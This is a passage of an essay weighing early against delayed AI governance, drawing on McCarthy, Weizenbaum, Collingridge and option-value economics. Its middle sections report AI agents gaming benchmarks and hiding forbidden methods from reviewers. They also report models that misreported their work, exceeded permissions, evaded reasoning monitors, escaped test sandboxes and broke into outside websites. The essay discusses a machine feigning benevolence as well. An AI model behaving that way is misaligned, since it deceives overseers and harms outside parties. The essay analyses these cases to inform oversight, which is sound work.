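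It is still far from what McCarthy had in mind. Chen and colleagues had to run tests to find out whether a model had become less deceptive, and they found their best methods by trying many and keeping those that scored well. Someone who understood the model as an engineer understands a bridge could have worked out much of this from the design.

A defender of McCarthy could answer that people can manage a thing without understanding its mechanism. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials have shown what they do, though nobody fully understands how they work. This answer is reasonable and saves part of the first reason, because the builders of a trained system will know more about it than anyone could have known in 1972. But a drug must exist before anyone can test it. If developers learn about their machines mainly by testing them, much of the knowledge McCarthy was waiting for will arrive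 after the capability, and he predicted that a much more intelligent machine would soon follow a human-level one.

### Asking the machine

Others shared McCarthy's hope that AI would help solve the problems it raised. Powell reports that Green's outline of the discussions at Villa Serbelloni mentioned "computer-driven filtering" and the "validation of new policy proposals". But some decisions have to be made before a machine can advise on them, such as whether that machine is safe to build.

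In his 1966 paper, Good had also expected the first ultraintelligent machine to help, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. But people would have to know it was docile before they could rely on what it told them, and a machine that was not docile might give the same reassuring answer. Good's 1970 story about a machine that picked its own operators shows what could go wrong.

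McCarthy did not state any such condition, presumably because he thought that a machine without human motives would have no reason to mislead anyone. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argued that it might still have one. More resources would help a machine with almost any goal, and it cannot pursue the goal if people destroy it. An unsafe machine might therefore pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful enough not to need to. The argument applies to machines that pursue their own goals over time, which a program that only answers questions may not do. McCarthy's machine with the reward button plainly does, so by his own account people should not take its advice about reward buttons.

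Honest advice can also be wrong, which matters less when people can check it. A chemist who doubted DENDRAL's answer could take another measurement of the compound. A prediction of what a policy will do to society over fifty years is much harder to check before those years have passed.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, make this objection to using AI for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. They worry that much of the research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, so even without sabotage by the AI, the results could contain systematic errors that both people and machines miss. People would then be confident that they had aligned the next system when they had not, whereas if nobody had found a solution, they would at least know that the problem remained.

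### An experiment with automated researchers

Chen and colleagues, two of whom worked at or with the AI company Anthropic, tested how much a machine could help on problems where results were fairly easy to check. They chose ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Standard public tests for such faults already existed. For each fault, they picked a small, openly available model and asked a team of AI agents to train the fault out of it.

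The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Four of them first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper on it, trained the small model for about thirty minutes and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. They could build on one another's results, but they were not allowed to train the small model on a stronger model's answers or on the benchmarks.

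The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 would therefore get 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. Because the geometric mean multiplies the shares together, a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

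The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, the best method also improved the model's score on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and most held up when an automated auditor questioned the model over several turns.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. The agents did equally well whether or not they started from a human idea.

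This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, so the agents had little to beat.

A smaller experiment came closer to the situation McCarthy imagined. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had yet to receive most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 used around 2,400 training examples to raise the early model's score on an alignment audit to 65 per cent. The released version, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. The audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix,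 and the early model had already received some alignment training. The result therefore does not show that a weaker model can make a stronger one safe in general.

Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, in ten it made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden method from the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one category. None of the cheating methods ended up among the reported results. But the reviewer and the final judge of suspected cheating also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have shared the agents' blind spots, and the true figure could be higher. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that others might.

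The study gives McCarthy's second reason some support. An AI system can help people correct AI systems, quickly and for about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers. The system in the study could do this because people had already decided what counted as deception or sycophancy and had built tests for it. Chen and colleagues say that without a benchmark for a fault, the agents have no goal to work toward, and that new or rare faults may have no benchmark. The need for so much human preparation is an argument for doing it early.

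### GPT-6.1 Astra

A month after that study, OpenAI gave people a reason to be careful about what an AI system tells them. On 28 September 2026 it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking first. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the model used outside tools and services without asking.

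OpenAI had released the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks earlier. It had described Astra as better aligned than the model before it, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. So the improvement did not carry over reliably to the next model.

Neither report gives the rate of deception or the size of the increase, and both rely on OpenAI's own account and the Wall Street Journal's. A model that misreports its work on a coding task will not necessarily mislead people about AI policy. But McCarthy's adviser would have to report accurately on matters far harder to check than its own actions, so an adviser that misreports its actions should not be presumed accurate on those matters.

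OpenAI's decision to shelve the model also counts in McCarthy's favour. OpenAI built the model, learned something new by testing it, and kept it from the public, which is roughly how he expected people to proceed. But OpenAI did not know why the model behaved as it did, and according to Engadget it planned to investigate the root cause. This counts against McCarthy's first reason, which requires builders to understand a problem before they run into it.

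OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger thezvi quotes the company's safety report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to the report, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. He thinks steady scores are a bad sign, because the tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise them. The figures he quotes cannot settle whether he is right, but they make it harder to treat a good score as proof that a model's advice is honest.

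These events also weaken McCarthy's 1973 argument that nobody would gain from an uncontrollable AI, because people can produce a machine that is hard to control while trying to build a useful one. Engadget reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped from their isolated test environments and broken into outside websites and services, including Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum. OpenAI presumably did not want this and gained nothing from it.

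### Early rules and the wrong technology

Today, the best argument for waiting is that rules made too early may target the wrong technology and deprive people of benefits they would otherwise have had. This argument does not assume that the builders understand everything or that the machine is trustworthy.

The people at Villa Serbelloni worked mostly on symbolic AI. If a government had asked them in the 1970s to draft detailed rules, they would probably have written them for programs whose knowledge and reasoning people had put in by hand. Powell observes that the harms they predicted eventually came about through methods they had not considered. Their rules would have missed those methods and might have burdened harmless programs for decades.

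McCarthy also told Michie that humanity had too many urgent technological problems to give up any method that might help with them. In his 1974 draft, he looked forward to cars that would drive children, old people and disabled people wherever they wanted to go. A rule that slowed research would delay such benefits. If the means of controlling AI also have to come from AI research, as he believed, the rule would delay those too. Chen and colleagues do not argue for waiting, but their results make this last point more plausible than it was in 1973, since their agents could not have done the work with models from a few years earlier.

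Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded much of this in 2010. They agreed that learning how to reduce the risks would become easier as advanced AI came closer, thought AI could bring enormous benefits, and doubted that anyone could enforce a global treaty restricting it. They still wanted to start early, because the stakes were so high and nobody could rule out unforeseen advances. They proposed starting with work whose benefits would build up over time, such as better forecasting, research on how to avoid an arms race, and the theory of machines that keep the same goals while they improve themselves.

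Some of that early work fit later machines poorly, which is the risk that worries people who prefer to wait. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped that an inspector could look at a machine's code and see what its goal was, as one could with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Programmers had written Deep Blue's search for winning positions directly into its code. Inspection works much less well for a trained neural network, because its code reveals little about what the network has learned.

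Better forecasting, cooperation between countries, and Michie's proposal to audit computer programs, however, are useful whatever technology the machines use. A government could require a company to let outsiders test its systems, or to report when one of them breaks into somebody else's computer, without specifying how the systems have to work. The danger of fixing on the wrong technology is a good reason to delay rules about how machines work internally, but a much weaker reason to delay learning how to test what they do.

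McCarthy did not think near-future machines needed much attention either. In his tenth point, he told Michie that AI based on existing knowledge was no different in kind from other advances in productivity. He expected it to affect society less than the home console (a computer terminal in every house) and the information systems that would come with it. He did not say whether the home console needed its own policy.

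## The case for attending to present machines and human values

Some people gave near-future computers much more attention than McCarthy did. They thought human-level AI was the wrong point of reference, because ordinary computers could already harm people and escape their control. They also considered it a moral question whether people should let a machine do a job, and predicting that the machine will be able to do it doesn't answer that question. Michie included papers by two of them, Richard Gregory and Joseph Weizenbaum, in the reading for Villa Serbelloni.

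### Gregory's buses and judges

Gregory was on the edge of the field when he wrote "Social implications of intelligent machines" (1971). According to Powell, Gregory spent three years at Edinburgh, later called the move there "naïve", and had gone to Bristol by 1970. He had studied philosophy, which Cambridge called moral sciences, and had been taught there by Bertrand Russell.

Gregory pointed out that nobody agreed on what intelligence was. He thought a machine's social consequences would differ greatly depending on the kind of intelligence it had. If he was right, people could know that a machine was as intelligent as an adult human and still be unable to predict its effects on society.

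Gregory's example of the horse-drawn bus has a similar lesson. An engineer could have known exactly how fast a bus went and how many passengers it carried without foreseeing that anyone would fall ill, because the illness depended on where builders put houses. Gregory also discussed earlier fears about the clock, the steam engine and the petrol engine, and thought the social history of engineering could help explain how unexpected effects arise.

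This is a good argument against relying on capability forecasts alone, but it also weakens the case for concentrating on present machines. If large effects have unnoticed origins, people can study existing computers closely and still miss those origins. The illness in the valleys was presumably easier to notice than its cause, which is a reason to watch for harm once a technology is in use and to be ready to trace it to its cause.

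Gregory used the prospect of a machine judge to argue that measuring outcomes cannot settle every question about social consequences, because some of the consequences are moral. Even if fewer people reoffended after a machine sentenced them than after a human judge did, someone would still have to decide whether a defendant is entitled to a judge who can answer for the sentence. Gregory thought the most important questions might concern "the ethics of responsibility".

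Gregory was right that good results would not be enough, though they still matter, because no judge, human or machine, should often convict the innocent. Courts have faced this problem even without human-level AI. Powell notes that algorithms now predict whether offenders will reoffend, and that they have replaced some of the judgement that judges used to exercise.

### Weizenbaum on programs that nobody understands

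Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) in *Science* a month before the meeting. He claimed that computers had so far affected society much less than the mass media suggested. Airline booking systems and computerised hospitals served only a small and mostly affluent part of the population.

Weizenbaum expected the computer's important effects to be indirect, like those of the microscope. When the microscope was invented, people commonly took disease for a punishment from God. It let them see tiny organisms, which prepared the way for the germ theory of disease and for Darwin, and these ideas helped weaken the power of the Church. Nobody in the mid-seventeenth century could have foreseen this. Weizenbaum thought the computer might change people's picture of themselves as deeply, and he was alarmed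 at how eagerly some of his colleagues concluded that the brain was "merely a meat machine".

He also had a more practical worry about the "enormous patchworks" that governments and armies relied on, which teams had put together over many years from whatever techniques worked. His examples were the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and the war games in the Pentagon. He had no complaint about DENDRAL, the chemistry program, or Mathlab, which did applied mathematics, because both rested on explicit theories. Unless Mathlab contained an error, a user who rejected its answer was disagreeing with a particular mathematical theory.

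By the time people began to use such a system, most of the original programmers had left and nobody understood all of it. Decisions followed rules that no one knew explicitly. Any large change was likely to stop the system working, so people could not improve the rules, and they had come to depend on the system too much to abandon it.

Weizenbaum quoted Wiener's warning that human criticism of a machine may come too late. Weizenbaum's reason was that users fall behind when a program is a huge patchwork and the people who wrote it have gone, which can happen even with a slow machine that has no intelligence.

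Weizenbaum thought responsibility disappeared when people no longer understood their computer systems. His father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but the young Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine its author and disagree. The Pentagon's systems had no author in this sense, so officials could believe they were making policy when nobody was answerable for "what the machine says".

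Weizenbaum described none of these systems in any detail. His one dated example was a programming error that destroyed 117 weather balloons in September 1971, but an ordinary mistake in a program does not show that nobody understands the program. He also exaggerated when he called such systems "immune to change", since organisations do replace old systems, though often late and at great expense. Still, Weizenbaum thought that the kind of dependence Michie feared in his computer-run city had already begun.

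They differed over the remedy. Weizenbaum opened with a parody of the typical essay on computers and society, which lists some dangers, promises technical cures and ends by asking for more money for computer research. Michie's call for research on "program-understanding programs" comes close to that pattern. Weizenbaum wanted people to ask "Do we need these things?" before asking "what electronic wizardry will make them safe?"

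He told computer scientists to be modest in their claims, to make the limits of their systems clear, and to decide for themselves what they were willing to build. He called the excuse that someone else would build it anyway immoral. It may be a bad excuse, but the prediction is often true, and he did not explain how one scientist's refusal would stop a government from getting a system it wanted.

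### Tasks to keep from able machines

In the 1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. It disturbed him that people read so much into it. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argued that there were things computers ought not to do and, according to RAND's *A Computer and Its Man*, kinds of research that nobody ought to do.

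McCarthy drafted a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book, saying that one of its main points was that computers could not be made to reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied this and quoted his own statement that he could see no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer might attain. But he confirmed that there were tasks computers should not be programmed to do, however intelligent they became. On this view, people can decide some questions about human-level AI long before it exists, because the answers do not depend on how good the machine is.

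Weizenbaum's main example was psychotherapy. McCarthy saw no objection to a program that cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the brain, also "cures" certain disorders, but harms the patient and perhaps the surgeon. He feared that patients of a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects, and that this image of what it means to be human would be "prohibitively costly" to the culture. *The Limits of Computation*, a recent account of his work, adds that he objected to a machine pretending to sympathize when it was only following its program.

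Bruce Buchanan of Stanford, who had worked on DENDRAL, tried to set the argument out as premises and a conclusion. As Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, puts it:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience cannot be put into language.
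3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

On this reading, the argument depends on a capability forecast after all. The second premise says that machines will never be able to do something, however well they reason. Weizenbaum did hold a version of it. He thought that a computer's experience of the world must differ from a person's, so its intelligence would always be "alien" in some human affairs. (Gregory, by contrast, had wanted machine intelligence to be substantially different from the human kind, to avoid its worst effects on society.)

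McCarthy replied two days later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), that deaf-blind people have very unusual experience and still develop views of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. The comparison doesn't settle the question, since they have human bodies and brains and grow up among other people. But Weizenbaum had not shown that different experience must prevent understanding, and if it doesn't, Buchanan's second premise fails.

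The argument about patients' self-image does not depend on that premise. A machine might understand a patient perfectly and still make the patient feel like an object. This is a claim about what happens to people, so evidence bears on it. McCarthy said that lobotomy does not cure anyone if it destroys essential parts of the personality. Similarly, researchers testing machine therapy could count damage to a patient's self-respect as a failed treatment. McCarthy also proposed a public debate on whether such a program would be immoral if its makers took the precautions customary in medicine for testing benefits and side effects. He did not support any existing candidate program and thought it was premature to work on one.

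Such a trial would address much of Weizenbaum's worry about individual patients. It would do less to address his worry about the culture, because a change in how a whole society thinks about people would affect the treated patients and the comparison group alike. He offered no evidence that this change would occur, and described his view that it would as a belief others might not share.

The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* connects his fear with ChatGPT's voice mode, which OpenAI introduced in September 2023. A few days later, the company's head of safety described "a quite emotional, personal conversation" with it. The remark shows that people can respond to a machine as they did to ELIZA even when they know how it was made, but not that the response harms them.

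### The replies to Weizenbaum

Buchanan accepted that many programs were hard to understand and that some managers had given technology too much responsibility. But he thought a competent manager would learn how a program reached its decisions and be willing to overrule it. Programmers could help by writing programs that displayed their reasoning and answered questions about their assumptions. This is a good answer to the problem of patchworks if programmers can build such programs. It does not help with the machine judge, because explaining a court sentence clearly does not settle whether a machine should have passed it.

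Buchanan also found Weizenbaum's moral rules too loose to apply. People sometimes want a system to treat them as anonymous units, as when they vote. Weizenbaum wanted scientists to give up projects whose side effects were irreversible and not entirely foreseeable, but almost any interesting research on energy, transport or communication would fail that test. He also told scientists to obey an inner voice when it said no, but Buchanan remarked that other people "do not necessarily feel safer" knowing that someone has consulted his conscience.

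McCarthy's objection was more political. Weizenbaum had called certain research "obscene", and McCarthy asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not doing such research. He thought the technology assessment movement was wrongly seeking the power to approve scientific work, and that Weizenbaum was helping it. The Office of Technology Assessment had no such power. But McCarthy had a fair point about vague rules, which leave much to the discretion of whoever applies them.

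The two men also argued about automatic speech recognition, which the American defence research agency was funding. Weizenbaum thought governments would use it to listen to telephone calls. He cited a newspaper report of August 1975 that the National Security Agency was already using computers to sort almost all cable and Telex messages leaving the United States. He believed the agency left telephone calls alone only because computers could not yet recognise speech. If so, one narrow advance would lead directly to mass surveillance. This example supports his claim that waiting for human-level AI is a mistake, but it also shows why people who care about present harms need to know what machines will soon be able to do.

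In a brief reply quoted by Powell, Michie wrote that a scientist who shared his belief that reason and technology were on balance forces for good would "react against Weizenbaum's demagogy". Someone could share that general confidence and still want to keep a machine from judging criminals. Weizenbaum's book did invite such reactions. Even the historian Philipp Sarasin (2022), who had no laboratory to defend, found it sweeping, contradictory and even backward-looking.

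### Powell's charge of postponement

Powell's criticism applies some of these objections to the Serbelloni group, whose members had read them. She argues that the participants named serious risks but put off action until "an arbitrary future when AI capabilities had advanced". She sees a parallel today in researchers who concentrate on future human-level AI and neglect harms that may come sooner.

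The charge of postponement is largely correct. According to Powell, Bobrow proposed government control over large data sets to limit their use by "political megalomaniacs". Green's outline also mentions state monitoring of access to large databases. Such databases already existed, so the group could have recommended these measures at once. Instead, they asked for more time in the closing statement, without saying how far machine intelligence would have to develop first.

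The mix of participants probably made this outcome more likely. Jacob Bronowski, whom the Rockefeller Foundation consulted, had thought the meeting deserved support if it kept to the theme and standard of Gregory's paper. But Gregory was absent, and Olson, the villa's director, was right to regret the absence of social scientists and philosophers. Michie used his questionnaire to ask about dates and a take-over. A political scientist might have asked who would own the city's networks, and a philosopher might have asked what a defendant was owed.

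It is harder to show that the group acted in bad faith. Powell would need evidence that participants privately thought the time for action had come while saying publicly that it had not. McCarthy took the same position in his letter before the meeting and in his drafts for three years afterwards. Balfour had no grant to lose and also doubted that the time was right. The threat from Lighthill mainly affected Michie, so it cannot by itself explain why the others signed.

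Michie's later conduct also counts against bad faith on his part. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, in which he wanted to consult experts on education and politics because the meeting had treated those subjects "superficially". He tried to hold another conference at Spetsai in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, and invited the historian Michael Hurst and the Labour politician Shirley Williams. He raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977 and proposed an undergraduate course on it at Edinburgh. If he had wanted only to protect his grants, he could have stopped after the closing statement. The evidence fits a group of cautious researchers, at least one of whom was worried about his funding, who signed a weaker statement than their discussion justified.

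The field continued to discuss the subject. *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973), published in the SIGART newsletter, records that that year's international AI conference devoted three sessions to funding, applications and impact. Its references include Weizenbaum's article and a memorandum by Rob Kling on how urban data systems shift power.

### AI as normal technology

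Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the strongest recent case for this position. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI may eventually change society as much as electricity did, but they expect the change to take decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to adopt the products. A laboratory may improve a method in months, but a hospital has to test the resulting product, retrain staff and work out who is liable for mistakes. Factories likewise gained little from electric motors until owners reorganised production around them.

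If adoption is slow, people will have time to correct mistakes as they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose designing controls around a predicted superintelligence. Some of those controls could do harm even if they worked as intended. Confining advanced AI to a few companies, for example, would leave society dependent on those companies and highly vulnerable if one failed.

They prefer resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A model that writes a persuasive email usually lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so they would put much of the defence in email filters and other protections at the receiving end. Governments can strengthen such protections without knowing how capable AI will become. Resilience also helps with Gregory's problem of unnoticed origins, because people can prepare to recover from harms they have not foreseen.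 It does less to address the objection to machine judges, which may apply even when nothing goes wrong.

Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that by "normal" they did not mean mundane or predictable. They still expected society's institutions to set much of the pace.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues expect a much more abrupt change. Their scenario *AI 2027* (2025) describes a company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. The company uses these systems itself, so it does not need hospitals or factories to adopt them. Each generation speeds up work on the next, and the most capable systems remain inside the company while the public uses weaker versions. Slow adoption elsewhere would then give people very little protection, and they might not recover from their first serious mistake.

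This is Good's intelligence explosion in a modern company, and it raises the same doubt about whether improvements would stay easy to find. But it shows a real gap in the case for resilience. When OpenAI's agents broke into websites, they put at risk people who had never chosen to use them. The stronger website security that Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend might have kept the agents out, but it would not have shown anyone outside OpenAI what the agents could do.

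The two sides are closer on this point than their forecasts suggest. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points they agreed on with Kokotajlo and some of his colleagues. They accepted that AI that could do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next few years. They also agreed that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, which would require officials to know something about systems that companies have not released.

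## Whether knowledge can come while control is still possible

Officials who learn about an unreleased AI system may still learn too late to do much about it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify changing it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his warning that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

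The dilemma is equally awkward for people who want to prepare early, because they may not know what to prepare for, and for people who want to wait, because they may be unable to act by the time they know exactly what to do.

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells one of Collingridge's own cases, the car. In this account, people in 1908 could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. By the time everyone could see these effects, so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

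When people worried about cars in 1908, they worried about dust. That July, a speaker in the House of Lords described how cars covered roadside cottagers in dust on Sunday afternoons, their only holiday (Hansard, 1908). He listed three remedies from a Royal Commission, which were to alter the car, treat the roads or regulate speed. All three were sensible, but none would have kept lead out of petrol. This is a problem for anyone who wants to consider only present machines, because the Commission was right about the immediate harm, which gave no hint of the larger ones.

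### Decisions that people can correct

Collingridge followed the philosopher Karl Popper in thinking that people cannot avoid error and should concentrate on finding and correcting it. He therefore recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible, rather than seeking better forecasts. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little harm, which they can soon undo.

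Genus and Stirling say that society should keep several technologies available so that it does not rely on one. They also say it should prefer many small units to a few huge ones that take years to build and need special infrastructure, and should continue looking for errors after a technology is in use. Small units can cost more to run, so a country may have to give up some economies of scale to be able to change technologies later.

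Collingridge also thought forecasts could help trap people. Energy planners who fear a shortage assume demand will grow quickly, and they build power stations to match. Consumers then use the extra power, which makes the forecast look correct. A bank could do something similar with AI. If it stops training clerks because it expects machines to replace them, it will soon depend on the machines whether or not they are any good.

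Collingridge wanted people to act early in ways that do not depend on knowing what will go wrong. A city that let AI run its traffic lights could try the system in one district first, keep the old controls working and retain staff who knew how to use them. Similarly, a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose files it has published for anyone to copy. His approach differs from both early preparation and waiting. Good and Michie wanted people to work out the dangers and design safeguards, but Collingridge would have doubted that they could identify the right dangers. McCarthy wanted to decide policy once people knew more, and Collingridge would have questioned whether they could still carry it out by then.

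Trial and error only works if the first mistake is small. Wiener's war machine could not be tried out in one district. Collingridge held that people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps. Read strictly, this would mean not building Good's ultraintelligent machine at all if an intelligence explosion were likely to follow. None of the early 1970s writers proposed this.

Croy objects that Collingridge still needs the predictions he claims to do without. Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, because nobody knew there would be any. The mistakes might also turn out to be rare or trivial. When a problem is urgent, such as finding a cure for AIDS, accepting less flexibility can be reasonable. Croy argues that if people were completely ignorant, they would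 have no reason to prefer a path that is easy to correct. He recommends developing several alternatives and making sure that some are easy to correct.

Croy is right, but Collingridge does not need much prediction. People can know that they could reverse a decision within a week without knowing what might make them want to. They cannot work out how much that ability is worth, though, without estimating how likely they are to need it and how bad the alternative would be.

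### Cases in which people managed both

Taken literally, the dilemma implies that nobody can ever control a technology, which is false. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with several decades of experience and finds that both knowledge and control vary considerably from case to case.

Regulators can start before they fully understand a new technology if it does harm in a familiar way. A new kind of engine, for example, still burns fuel and gives off gases that chemists know how to measure. In other cases, control is strong even though knowledge is poor. Nobody could calculate all the ways in which a nuclear reactor or an airliner might fail, but a fairly small number of skilled organisations ran them and added multiple layers of protection. Strict control of such frightening accidents also met almost no political opposition. The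 article counts both industries as successes, but acknowledges that a few decades may be too short to judge very rare disasters.

Research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, is perhaps the closest precedent for AI. In the early 1970s some experts feared that a modified organism might escape and spread catastrophically, but they could not say how likely this was. Public agencies paid for much of the research and the scientists knew one another, so they could pause the work while they assessed the risk. They then resumed it under tighter laboratory rules, and the catastrophe did not happen. This may show good judgement, though according to the article everyone may have been lucky.

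Control has been harder when people discovered that a familiar product did harm in a new way. Chlorofluorocarbons seemed harmless until chemists found in the 1970s that they destroyed the ozone layer. By then companies had a stake in selling them, and honest scientific doubt became mixed up with commercial advocacy. The article also lists AI among several technologies that are hard to regulate because a single term covers many different activities. A rule about "AI" may burden a harmless program while missing a dangerous one.

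AI has features of both the easy cases and the hard ones. An AI system that breaks into a website does a familiar kind of harm, and people already know how to make websites more secure. Like reactors, the most capable systems come from a few expert organisations. But operators of a standard reactor learn from years with the same design, while an AI company may replace its best model within months. As OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra, good experience with one model may be a poor guide to the next.

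### The value of waiting

Economists had put a value on keeping a decision open some years before Collingridge. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody knew its value and nobody could restore it afterwards. They showed that preserving it has an extra value if people may learn more before deciding. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

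The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that people can preserve or turn into farmland. Preserving it permanently is worth 320 if the forest proves valuable and 60 if it does not. Preserving it for now and farming it later is worth 140 either way. If the two possibilities are equally likely, a promise to preserve the forest forever is worth 190, the average of 320 and 60. But someone who waits can preserve the forest if it proves valuable and farm it if it does not, which is worth 230, the average of 320 and 140. Clearing the forest today is therefore the best choice only if it is worth more than 230, not just more than 190.

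Waiting has this value only if people are uncertain, one of their options is hard to undo, and they will learn something in the meantime. The OECD points out that delay gains nothing when people cannot resolve their ignorance.

In the forest, only clearing is irreversible, but with AI both deployment and regulation can be hard to undo. People may come to depend on a system, or copy it so widely that nobody can withdraw it. Regulation may make companies spend money they cannot recover, or delay a medicine until it is too late for some patients. If a rule limits advanced AI to a few companies, they will have good reason to defend the rule long after its purpose has gone.

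In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) uses a numerical example to show how closely the two kinds of irreversibility can balance. A government can eliminate a source of pollution, either now or in ten years, for an unrecoverable $2 billion. Each ton of pollution does $20 of damage a year, a figure that in ten years will turn out to be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits favours acting now by $0.5 billion, but waiting is worth about $87 million more than acting now, because there is an even chance that the government will not need to spend the $2 billion at all.

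Pindyck assumed that 2 per cent of the accumulated pollution disappears each year. If only 1 per cent does, the damage lasts longer and acting now becomes better than waiting by $162 million. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing* combines the two effects in a model with no final date. In that model, unrecoverable costs favour adopting a policy later, while irreversible damage favours adopting it earlier.

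Pindyck also finds that more uncertainty can increase the advantage of waiting. If the damage per ton could be either nothing or $40, the average is the same and the worst case is worse, but the advantage of waiting rises to $506 million. This is because the government will act in ten years if the damage proves high, so the extra uncertainty only increases what it may save if the damage proves to be zero. The result does not apply directly to AI, because Pindyck assumes that the government is certain to learn the truth in time and be able to act on it, and neither is certain for AI.

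### An example with invented numbers

The following example adds that doubt. All the numbers are invented, and none is an estimate of the risk from AI.

Suppose a danger is real with probability 0.1 and costs 100 if nobody controls it. Acting now costs 5 and removes the danger completely. If people wait and the danger is real, they recognise and control it in time with probability *q*, at a cost of 10. Otherwise they suffer the full loss of 100. The expected loss from waiting is therefore

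0.1 × [10*q* + 100(1 − *q*)] = 0.1 × (100 − 90*q*)

If *q* is 0.9, waiting has an expected loss of 1.9 and is much better than acting now. If *q* is 0.4, the expected loss of waiting is 6.4 and acting now is better. The two choices have the same expected loss when *q* is about 0.56. Good and McCarthy could have disagreed about whether to wait even if they agreed on every number except *q*.

Now suppose that people can spend 1 on study and preparation, which raises *q* from 0.4 to 0.8. Their expected loss is then 1 + 0.1 × (100 − 72), or 3.8. This is less than the loss from acting now or from simply waiting, so it is the best choice in this case. But changing the assumptions can change the answer:

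| Change to the example | Act now | Wait (*q* = 0.4) | Study, then wait (*q* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| An uncontrolled danger costs 1,000 | 5 | 60.4 | 21.8 |
| The danger has a probability of 0.01 | 5 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Acting now works only half the time | 10 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| Study raises *q* only to 0.45 | 5 | 6.4 | 7.0 |

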